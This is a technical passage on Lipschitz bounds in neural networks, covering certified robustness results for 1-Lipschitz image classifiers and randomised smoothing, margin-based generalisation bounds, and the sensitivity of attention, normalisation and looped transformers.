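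The table compares LipNeXt with two earlier 1-Lipschitz convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. All figures except the sizes are percentages.

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | at 72/255 | at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
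| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| LipNeXt, with generated images | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Without extra data, the larger LipNeXt had higher certified accuracy at the smallest radius but lower at the other two. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset, and adding images from a diffusion model to the training set largely solved it. AOL shows the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, with the lowest ordinary accuracy in the table but the highest certified accuracy at the largest radius among the networks trained without generated images.

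On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius:

| Network | Parameters | Radius | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet, with generated images | 86 million | 36/255 | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| LiResNet | 51 million | 1 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

Training for the larger radius lowered LipNeXt's ordinary accuracy from 57.0% to 41.0%. At the smaller radius, its advantage over a network with less than a twentieth of its parameters is only half a percentage point, although that network had extra training images.

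The main alternative is randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes a majority vote. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the two leading approaches for Euclidean perturbations. Both rely on the same ratio. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $s$ and class $i$ wins with probability $p_i$, then $\Phi^{-1}(p_i)$ is a $1/s$-Lipschitz function of the input, whatever the original network. The difference between two such scores is $2/s$-Lipschitz, which gives the radius

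$$\frac s2\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\Big)$$

for the two most likely classes. With $s=0.5$ and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.64. Smoothing works with any network, but it often takes thousands of forward passes per image, and its guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence because sampling can only estimate the probabilities.

### What the certificates leave out

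A certified radius guarantees only that the prediction stays the same throughout the certified ball. A wrong prediction therefore stays wrong throughout the ball, and outside a labelled test set we don't know which predictions are wrong.

The guarantee also covers only changes that are small in the chosen norm. Adding 10 levels out of 255 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image looks mild, but the change has Euclidean length 2.2, five times the largest radius in the CIFAR-10 table.

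Finally, the theorem holds for exact real arithmetic, but software rounds. Power iteration also underestimates the spectral norm, which makes the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe an attack on the implementation of GloRo, a well-known method of this kind. The software certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at radius 1.58, although there were many adversarial examples within that distance. Gram iteration avoids the underestimate by approaching the norm from above. Brau and colleagues also note that LipNeXt trains in reduced precision, so whether $K=1$ holds, as claimed, depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

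### The spectrally normalised margin bound

A network with a large certified radius at its training examples should also classify similar new examples correctly. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, turn this intuition into a theorem. Let a bias-free network have weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_D$ and activations that are $\rho_j$-Lipschitz and map zero to zero. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of $n$ independent training examples, every such network and every $\gamma>0$ satisfy

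$$\Pr[\text{error}]\le\hat E_\gamma+\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\lVert X\rVert\,R}{\gamma\,n}\ln m+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right),$$

$$R=\Big(\prod_{j=1}^D\rho_j\lVert W_j\rVert\Big)\left(\sum_{j=1}^D\left(\frac{\lVert W_j^\top-M_j^\top\rVert_{2,1}}{\lVert W_j\rVert}\right)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}.$$

Here $\hat E_\gamma$ is the fraction of training examples with a margin of at most $\gamma$, $\lVert X\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared input lengths, and $m$ is the largest layer width. The symbol $\tilde O$ omits constants and logarithmic factors. The first factor of $R$ is the product bound on the Lipschitz constant. The second factor, $C$, measures how far the weights are from reference matrices $M_j$ fixed in advance, such as zero or, for a residual network, the identity. The norm $\lVert W_j^\top\rVert_{2,1}$ is the sum of the lengths of the neurons' incoming weight vectors.

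If no input is longer than $B$, then $\lVert X\rVert\le B\sqrt n$. Writing $\hat K$ for the product bound, the main term is at most

$$\frac{B\,\hat K\,C}{\gamma\sqrt n}=\frac{B}{r}\cdot\frac{C}{\sqrt{2n}},\qquad r=\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt2\,\hat K},$$

apart from the logarithm. Since $r$ is the certified radius of an example with margin $\gamma$, the bound improves when certified radii are large relative to the inputs.

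The proof replaces each weight matrix with a nearby one from a finite list and counts the networks that result. The later layers multiply an error introduced in one layer by at most the product of their spectral norms, which is why a product of spectral norms appears in the bound.

Dividing by $\hat K$ is essential because, as *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out, a bound based on the raw margin would be invalid. Scaling up the weights of a bias-free network would make such a bound arbitrarily small without changing any prediction. In Bartlett and colleagues' bound, with $M_j=0$, the overall scale of the weights cancels, but rescaling individual neurons can still change the bound.

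### Whether the bounds are informative

The numerical value of the bound is usually too large to be useful. For example, a ten-layer network with orthogonal matrices of size $1000\times1000$ and $M_j=0$ has a product bound of 1, the best one could hope for, but $C=(10\cdot1000^{2/3})^{3/2}\approx31{,}600$. With 50,000 examples, the main term is about $141B/\gamma$, even if the hidden constants and logarithms equal 1. If the network correctly classifies examples from at least two classes, no margin can exceed $2\sqrt2B$, so the term is at least 50. Since a probability is never more than 1, the bound gives no information. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 12 billion examples.

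The bound could still rank networks correctly. Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet, a convolutional image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with its true labels and with random ones. The product of spectral norms rose with the excess risk (test error minus training error) and was larger for random labels. It kept growing after the excess risk levelled off, but dividing it by the margins removed this growth. The raw margins looked similar for true and random labels, whereas the margins divided by $R\lVert X\rVert/n$ were clearly smaller for random labels. These divided margins were also much larger for MNIST, an easier dataset than CIFAR-10.

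This is good evidence that the ratio provides information that neither the margin nor $K$ provides alone. But it comes from one architecture and a few datasets, and the ranking is coarse. By this measure, CIFAR-100 looked as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels, even though networks can generalise to some extent on CIFAR-100. Weight decay had no visible effect on the normalised margins.

Béthune and colleagues derive a generalisation guarantee that does not depend on the architecture. It applies to classifiers that answer only when a 1-Lipschitz score exceeds a threshold $t$ in absolute value. The number of examples these classifiers need depends on their VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that they can label in every possible way. This dimension is finite, so enough data always brings the test error close to the training error. However, it grows like $(1/t)^d$ for inputs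 with $d$ coordinates. For CIFAR-10 images and $t=1$, the paper's formula gives a VC dimension above $10^{2000}$.

Experiments show that constraining the Lipschitz constant helps at realistic sample sizes. Béthune and colleagues trained 1-Lipschitz networks on between 2% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 training set. With a small $\tau$, the gap between training and validation accuracy was small, but accuracy soon stopped improving. A larger $\tau$ required more data to close the gap. *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) fitted networks to samples of 1-Lipschitz functions. Unconstrained ReLU networks were slightly more accurate than GroupSort networks when the samples had no noise. With noise, the ReLU networks overfitted and reached a Lipschitz constant of nearly 2.7, and the GroupSort networks did better.

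## Sensitivity of transformers

The product bound requires every layer to have a finite Lipschitz constant, and standard attention does not have one. In a real transformer, a normalisation layer keeps the inputs of attention inside a bounded region, where attention does have a finite constant. However, the normalisation layer is very steep near zero, so a bound for a whole transformer can be finite but extremely large.

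### Why dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant

An attention head takes $n$ token vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and multiplies each by three learned matrices, which gives every token a query, a key and a value. The score of token $j$ for token $i$ is the inner product of $i$'s query and $j$'s key, divided by the square root of their dimension. It has the form $x_i^\top Ax_j$, where the matrix $A$ combines the query and key matrices. A softmax over $j$ turns the scores into weights $P_{ij}$ that sum to 1, and the head outputs

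$$f_i=\sum_j P_{ij}\,W_Vx_j .$$

The attention scores have degree 2 in the token vectors, so doubling every vector quadruples the scores. The softmax keeps the attention weights between 0 and 1, but when one token vector moves, its scores change faster the larger the norms of the others are. The weights also multiply value vectors that grow with the token vectors.

Three tokens are enough to see the effect. Let them be the single numbers $0$, $t$ and $-t$, with $A=W_V=1$. The first token's scores are all zero, so its output is the average of the tokens, which is 0. If the first token moves to a small number $h$, its scores for the other two become $ht$ and $-ht$, their weights become approximately $(1+ht)/3$ and $(1-ht)/3$, and the output becomes

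$$f_1\approx\frac{h+t(1+ht)-t(1-ht)}{3}=\frac{1+2t^2}{3}\,h .$$

The slope is 1 at $t=1$, 67 at $t=10$ and 6,667 at $t=100$, so no single $K$ works for all inputs. At $t=100$, moving the first token by 0.03 changes its output from 0 to about 95.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that dot-product self-attention is not Lipschitz continuous in any $\ell_p$ norm. When one token is zero, its attention is uniform, and some entries of the Jacobian grow in proportion to the variance of the other tokens, which is unbounded. The result still holds when biases are added to the queries and keys.

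They also proposed a version of attention that does have a global Lipschitz constant. Its scores are proportional to minus the squared distances between queries and keys, which are computed with the same matrix. A very distant token then gets almost no weight, so a small movement cannot suddenly give it a large weight. In the example, the slope becomes $(1+4t^2e^{-t^2})/(1+2e^{-t^2})$, which never exceeds 1.65. For a sequence of $n$ tokens, Kim and colleagues prove a Euclidean bound that grows roughly like $\sqrt n\log n$.

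### Bounds that depend on token length and sequence length

Standard attention is Lipschitz as long as the tokens stay in a bounded region. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, prove that if no token is longer than $R$, one attention head satisfies

$$K\le\sqrt3\,\lVert W_V\rVert\,\sqrt{\lVert A\rVert^2R^4(4n+1)+n}.$$

Distances here are Euclidean over all the tokens together. When $R$ is large, the bound is roughly proportional to $R^2\sqrt n$. With $\lVert W_V\rVert=\lVert A\rVert=1$, $R=10$ and $n=100$, it is about 3,470. Masked attention, where each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, has a similar bound with $n+1$ in place of $4n+1$.

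The factor $\sqrt n$ arises when all $n$ tokens attend to the same token. Moving that token by 1 then moves all $n$ outputs by 1 (taking $W_V$ as the identity), which is a total Euclidean distance of $\sqrt n$. Castin and colleagues prove that the worst case grows this fast until $n$ is exponentially large in $R^2$. They estimate that the relevant exponents for BERT and GPT-2 are in the hundreds or more, so no real text is long enough to reach that length.

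Another bound does not depend on $n$ but contains the factor $e^{2\lVert A\rVert R^2}$. With $\lVert W_V\rVert=1$ and $\lVert A\rVert R^2=10$, this bound is about $1.5\times10^{10}$, and it is tighter than the bound above only for sequences of more than about $10^{17}$ tokens.

The growth with $R^2$ is less typical. If all the tokens grow longer while their directions stay fixed, the softmax usually ends up giving each token's full attention to a single token, possibly itself. The weights then stop changing, and the local Lipschitz constant tends to at most $\lVert W_V\rVert\sqrt n$. The exceptions are inputs with ties for the highest score, such as the three-token example, where the first token scores zero with every token. The set of such inputs has zero volume, but attention can still be very sensitive near them.

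Castin and colleagues measured the Jacobian norm of attention layers on extracts of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. In BERT and in an untrained GPT-2, the norm grew roughly like $n^{1/4}$. Inputs built to be sensitive, with one token at one point and all the others at another, gave the predicted $\sqrt n$ growth. In the trained GPT-2, the norm could grow faster than $\sqrt n$. This seems to be because token vectors in longer texts also had different norms after LayerNorm, so $R$ changed along with $n$.

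### How the attention weights affect sensitivity

A bound based only on $R$ and $n$ ignores where the attention goes. For one token with attention weights $p$, the Jacobian of the softmax is $\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top$. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, prove that its spectral norm is at most

$$p_{(1)}\,\big(1-p_{(1)}+p_{(2)}\big),$$

where $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ are the two largest weights. The maximum of $\tfrac12$, which is the softmax's global Lipschitz constant, occurs when two tokens share the attention equally. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 the norm is 0.18, and with equal weights on 100 tokens it is 0.01. The softmax is therefore least sensitive when attention is either concentrated on one token or spread evenly over many.

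For the whole head at a given input, with the tokens as the rows of a matrix $X$, they obtain

$$\lVert J\rVert\le\lVert W_V\rVert\Big(\lVert P\rVert+2\,\lVert X\rVert^2\,\lVert A\rVert\,\max_i\lVert\mathrm{diag}(P_i)-P_i^\top P_i\rVert\Big),$$

where $P_i$ is the $i$-th row of the attention matrix $P$. In the three-token example at $t=10$, the true norm is 67 and this bound gives 134. The formula of Castin and colleagues gives 625, though it covers every input with tokens of length up to 10 instead of a single point.

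The new bound can grow faster with $n$ than the older one, but Yudin and colleagues found it tighter on several image transformers. They also used it to design a training penalty that makes the softmax less sensitive. The penalty lowered the Jacobian norm of the whole model and improved its robustness to adversarial images. Low sensitivity can also make an attention head learn slowly, because the gradients that reach its queries and keys pass through the same softmax Jacobian. These gradients almost vanish when attention is nearly uniform or nearly all on one token.

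### What normalisation adds

RMSNorm and LayerNorm provide the limit $R$ that these bounds require. With gains of 1, the output of RMSNorm has length at most $\sqrt d$ for any input. For the 768-dimensional tokens of GPT-2 Small, this maximum is 27.7, which matches the average length that Castin and colleagues measured before training.

The normalisation layer has its own slope, however. Differentiating the formula for RMSNorm gives

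$$J(h)=\frac{1}{r(h)}\,\mathrm{diag}(g)\left(I-\frac{hh^\top}{d\,r(h)^2}\right).$$

The matrix in brackets never lengthens a vector, so the slope is at most the largest absolute gain divided by $r(h)$. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (Buehlmaier, 2026) proves the same bound for LayerNorm, with the standard deviation of the coordinates in place of their root mean square. At $h=0$, $r(h)$ reduces to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so the slope is at most $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ for gains of 1. The table gives the slope of RMSNorm in two or more dimensions with $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$.

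| Root mean square of $h$ | 0 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 316 | 302 | 95 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |

LayerNorm can be very sensitive to small changes even when the input vector is long. The vector $(100,100,100)$ has no spread around its mean, so LayerNorm has its maximum slope of 316 there. LayerNorm normalises each token separately, so the token with the smallest spread can make a whole block sensitive, even if the average token looks normal.

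Since both factors are finite, normalisation followed by attention has a global Lipschitz constant, as long as $\varepsilon$ is not zero. This constant is of little use for bounding a deep model. GPT-2 Small has 24 residual blocks, and even if everything in each block apart from the normalisation had constant 1, the product bound would be $(1+316)^{24}\approx10^{60}$. This figure assumes that the residual stream is close to zero at every block, which cannot normally happen, because a sizeable contribution from one block moves the stream away from zero before the next.

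### A longer residual stream makes pre-norm blocks less sensitive

Away from zero, a pre-norm block $F(\mathrm{Norm}(h))$ has degree 0 in the residual stream $h$. By the scaling rule for Jacobians, multiplying $h$ by ten makes the block ten times less sensitive to a change of fixed size. The skip connection still passes the change on in full, so each residual layer becomes more like the identity map as the norm of $h$ grows.

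How fast the stream grows depends on whether successive blocks add vectors in similar directions. A hundred mutually perpendicular steps of length 1 end at a distance of 10 from the start, whereas a hundred steps in the same direction end at a distance of 100. *Loop-μP* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) found both patterns in untrained transformers. In an ordinary transformer, the layers have independent weights and add nearly perpendicular vectors, so the length of the stream grows like the square root of the depth. A looped transformer applies the same stack of layers repeatedly, so the vectors it adds are positively correlated and the length grows linearly with the number of loops.

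A rough calculation shows how much this growth can affect a Lipschitz bound. Suppose a network has 100 residual blocks, numbered by $l$, and the slope of each block's contribution is 1 when the stream has length 1 and inversely proportional to the stream's length as it grows.

| Length of the stream at block $l$ | Slope of the block's contribution | Product bound for 100 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $2^{100}\approx10^{30}$ |
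| $\sqrt l$ | $1/\sqrt l$ | about $1.5\times10^7$ |
| $l$ | $1/l$ | 101 |

The last two bounds are local because they hold only for inputs whose streams have these lengths. They also describe networks whose later blocks have less and less effect, so a low bound is not necessarily a good sign.

In looped models, the growth destabilises training and changes the best learning rate. Wang and colleagues prevent it by multiplying each block's contribution by a factor proportional to $1/(N\sqrt L)$ for a stack of $L$ layers looped $N$ times. The learning rate tuned on the smallest model was then still the best one tested for up to 8 loops and up to 384 layers in total. The factor $1/N$ also limits the product bound. For one block with slope at most 1, applied $N$ times, the bound is $(1+1/N)^N$, which never exceeds 2.72.

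### Sensitivity and stability in looped transformers

Buehlmaier studied a looped transformer that keeps a fraction $\rho$ of its state in each iteration:

$$h_{t+1}=\rho h_t+f(h_t,e),$$

where $e$ is the encoded input and $f$ is the contribution of a pre-norm block. If the state settles at some $h^*$, then $f(h^*,e)=(1-\rho)h^*$, so

$$\lVert h^*\rVert=\frac{\lVert f(h^*,e)\rVert}{1-\rho}.$$

Normalisation keeps the numerator roughly constant, so raising $\rho$ lengthens the settled state and makes the block less sensitive. The table shows results for one small model with random weights, 16 tokens and 32 coordinates per token. The slopes are spectral norms of Jacobians at the settled state, and the lengths follow from the formula.

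| $\rho$ | Length of the settled state | Slope of the block | Slope of the whole loop | Spectral radius of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 33 | 1.63 | 1.74 | 0.93 |
| 0.50 | 46 | 1.23 | 1.48 | 0.90 |
| 0.70 | 77 | 0.83 | 1.30 | 0.97 |
| 0.90 | 267 | 0.24 | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| 0.95 | 544 | 0.12 | 1.02 | 0.99 |

From the first row to the last, the state becomes about 17 times longer and the block becomes about 14 times less sensitive. The whole loop still has a slope above 1 in every row, so its Lipschitz constant doesn't guarantee that the state settles.

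The loop still settled, because the long-run effect of repeated application depends on the spectral radius, the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue. For example, the matrix $\begin{pmatrix}0.9&5\\0&0.9\end{pmatrix}$ can stretch a vector more than fivefold in one step, but both its eigenvalues are 0.9, so repeated multiplication shrinks every vector towards zero. The spectral radius was below 1 at every settled state that Buehlmaier found. One or two of the ten random initialisations, depending on $\rho$, did not settle within 20,000 iterations. A Lipschitz constant above 1 is therefore weak evidence of instability in a loop, and $\rho<1$ guarantees only that the state stays bounded.

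In a second experiment, Buehlmaier shrank the settled state and the input together by factors down to 0.003. The slope of the block rose from 0.24 to 981, while the slope multiplied by the smallest token's spread stayed between 2.2 and 4.2, which is close to the inverse proportionality that homogeneity of degree 0 predicts. When only the state shrank and the input kept its normal size, the slope levelled off near 4, so the input normally kept this model out of LayerNorm's steep region.

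A stable model did not necessarily settle into a useful state. After training on a task that required copying a symbol across several positions, one model had a spectral radius of about 0.72, down from 0.84 before training. Its answers were all correct after 8 iterations, the number used in training, but no better than chance from 12 iterations onwards. All the trained models were tiny, with at most 32 coordinates per token, so it is unclear how far these results apply to large ones.

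### Training transformers with an enforced Lipschitz bound

Instead of relying on normalisation, one can limit the weights so that a chosen Lipschitz bound holds throughout training. In 2025, researchers did this for transformers with up to 145 million parameters. They removed every normalisation layer, including the one for queries and keys, along with a function that limited the size of the logits. They then changed three other parts of the model:

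- The residual connection became the weighted average $\frac{N-1}{N}x+\frac1N F(x)$ for a model with $N$ residual blocks. It is 1-Lipschitz whenever $F$ is, whereas the bound for $x+F(x)$ doubles at every block.
- The attention scores were inner products divided by the dimension $d$ instead of $\sqrt d$, and the attention output was divided by 3. If queries, keys and values all have a root mean square of at most 1, attention is then 1-Lipschitz with respect to its three inputs together. The division by 3 compensates for the token vector entering three times.
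- GELU, divided by its largest slope of 1.1289, replaced the squared ReLU, which has no global Lipschitz constant.

Input and output distances are the root mean square of the change in the most affected token.

The optimiser mattered as much as the architecture. Muon's updates have a spectral norm of at most $\eta$, and weight decay shrinks the matrix by a factor of $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step. The new norm is therefore at most

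$$(1-\eta\lambda)\lVert W\rVert+\eta,$$

which cannot exceed $1/\lambda$ if $\lVert W\rVert$ starts below it. Adam's updates have no such limit on their spectral norm.

For a stricter limit, the researchers corrected the weights after each training step, for example by spectral normalisation. A "soft cap" instead replaces $W$ with $W-\alpha WW^\top W$, then applies the same formula to the result with a plus sign. This changes each singular value $s$ to $s-\alpha s^3$ and then partly reverses the change. With $\alpha=0.1$, a singular value of 2 becomes 1.37, 1 becomes 0.97, and 0.1 hardly changes. A "hard cap" approximates $\min(s,\sigma_{\max})$, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value allowed.

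This worked well on small problems. Two fully connected CIFAR-10 classifiers had similar accuracy, but the one trained with Muon and a soft cap had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2, compared with 7,619 for the one trained with AdamW and weight decay. The first classifier was also more robust in practice, as fooling it took larger adversarial perturbations. A transformer with 2 million parameters and a bound below 2 reached a validation loss of 1.29 on Shakespeare's text, compared with 1.47 for a published baseline, though the baseline used a different optimiser and may have been poorly tuned.

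On internet text, a small bound reduced accuracy much more. Accuracy is the share of next tokens predicted correctly. The table compares 145-million-parameter models with the baseline, a heavily optimised version of GPT-2.

| Model | $\sigma_{\max}$ | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, with normalisation | none | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
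| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| Hard cap | 8 | $10^{105}$ | 0.7 billion | 34.8% | 71 |
| Soft cap | 8 | $10^{110}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| Spectral normalisation | 16 | $10^{264}$ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |

The last model matched the baseline but needed four times as many tokens. The modified architecture diverged without any limit on the weights, so the limits replaced at least part of normalisation's stabilising effect. They also kept the activations about a thousand times smaller than the baseline's, which might be useful for low-precision arithmetic.

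### What a bound of $10^{264}$ does and does not imply

The bound comes from a calculation in two passes. The first pass limits the size of the activations. It starts from embeddings with a root mean square of at most 1 and multiplies by the norms of the weight matrices in each block. The second pass uses these limits to bound the slope of each attention layer, and combines the layers with the rule for weighted averages:

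$$K\leftarrow\Big(1-\frac1N\Big)K+\frac1N\,K\,K_{\text{block}} .$$

If all the weight norms are at most 1, neither pass produces any growth. At $\sigma_{\max}=16$, the first pass gives a bound on the activations that is far too loose. A feed-forward block contains two matrices, so it could multiply the activations by $16^2/1.1289\approx227$. The model has 24 residual blocks, and averaging with the skip connection reduces this factor to $(23+227)/24\approx10.4$. Twelve feed-forward blocks therefore allow growth by a factor of $10.4^{12}$, or more than $10^{12}$, whereas the largest activation in a sample of 393,000 tokens was 160. The second pass loosens the bound further, because the slope of attention can grow with the square of the activations.

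This is strong evidence that the bound is extremely loose for ordinary text. Also, if the model's scores never change by more than 1,000, a slope of $10^{264}$ could last only for a distance of $10^{-261}$, which is far smaller than 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic can represent. Text inputs are also sequences of embeddings from a finite list, so two different embeddings cannot be arbitrarily close.

However, small activations do not show that the model is insensitive. In the three-token example, tokens of size 160 give a slope of about 17,000 in a single layer, and slopes of that size could compound with depth. Determining the model's actual sensitivity would also require lower bounds, such as the largest Jacobian norm found on real text. The certified radius is calculated from the upper bound, so it is equally small whether the bound is loose or the model is sensitive. With a margin of 10, a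 bound of $10^{264}$ certifies a radius of about $10^{-263}$. The 10-Lipschitz model would certify a radius of around 1 at that margin, but it predicts text badly.

### Replacing normalisation with bounded functions

Another way to keep the inputs of attention bounded is to apply an S-shaped function to each coordinate separately. Dynamic Tanh (DyT) and Dynamic erf (Derf) use

$$\mathrm{DyT}(x)=g\odot\tanh(\alpha x)+\beta,\qquad \mathrm{Derf}(x)=g\odot\mathrm{erf}(\alpha x+s)+\beta,$$

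where erf is a rescaled version of the normal distribution function $\Phi$ with values between $-1$ and $1$, and $g$, $\alpha$, $s$ and $\beta$ are trained. With gains of 1 and no shift $\beta$, the output has length at most $\sqrt d$, the same limit as for RMSNorm. The Lipschitz constant is $\lvert\alpha\rvert$ for DyT and about $1.13\,\lvert\alpha\rvert$ for Derf, so there is no steep region near zero unless training makes $\alpha$ large.

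Unlike RMSNorm, these functions are not scale-invariant. RMSNorm maps $(6,2)$ and $(60,20)$ to the same vector, $(1.342,\,0.447)$. With $\alpha=0.5$, DyT maps them to $(0.995,\,0.762)$ and $(1.000,\,1.000)$. DyT is close to a 1-homogeneous function for small inputs, where $\tanh(\alpha x)\approx\alpha x$, and close to a 0-homogeneous one for large inputs, where only the signs of the coordinates remain. RMSNorm preserves the ratio between coordinates (apart from its gains), while DyT loses it when the coordinates are large. These functions also lack LayerNorm's invariance to adding the same number to every coordinate.

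As the residual stream grows, DyT's slope can therefore shrink much faster than RMSNorm's. At a root mean square of 10, RMSNorm has a slope of 0.1. For a coordinate equal to 10, DyT with $\alpha=0.5$ has a slope of only 0.00009, so a small change in that coordinate barely affects the output. With DyT, rescaling the stream as in the symmetry of pre-norm transformers changes the logits unless one also divides every $\alpha$ by the same factor. The weights before a DyT layer are not scale-invariant either, so the argument that weight decay only sets their effective learning rate no longer applies exactly.

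Transformers seem to work well without the exact invariance. Chen, Lu and colleagues compared many pointwise functions in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* and found that Derf performed best. The table gives their results for image classification, image generation and a DNA task. FID measures how far generated images are from real ones, so lower is better.

| Measure | LayerNorm | DyT | Derf |
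|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 82.3% | 82.5% | 82.8% |
| Image generation, FID | 45.91 | 45.66 | 43.94 |
| DNA accuracy | 86.9% | 86.9% | 87.3% |

They also tested which properties of the function matter. With a linear function, which is 1-homogeneous apart from its shift, the image classifier failed to train. Clipping it to a fixed range gave 82.2% accuracy, almost as good as LayerNorm. Functions that grow logarithmically also reached 82.1–82.2%, so the function need not be bounded, though clipping usually helped slightly. Mixing a small linear term into erf lowered accuracy from 82.6% to 82.4%, and an equal mixture failed to train. Limiting large activations thus appears to matter more than ignoring their scale. The models with Derf had a higher training loss than those with normalisation, so Chen and colleagues attribute Derf's advantage to better generalisation rather than a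 closer fit.
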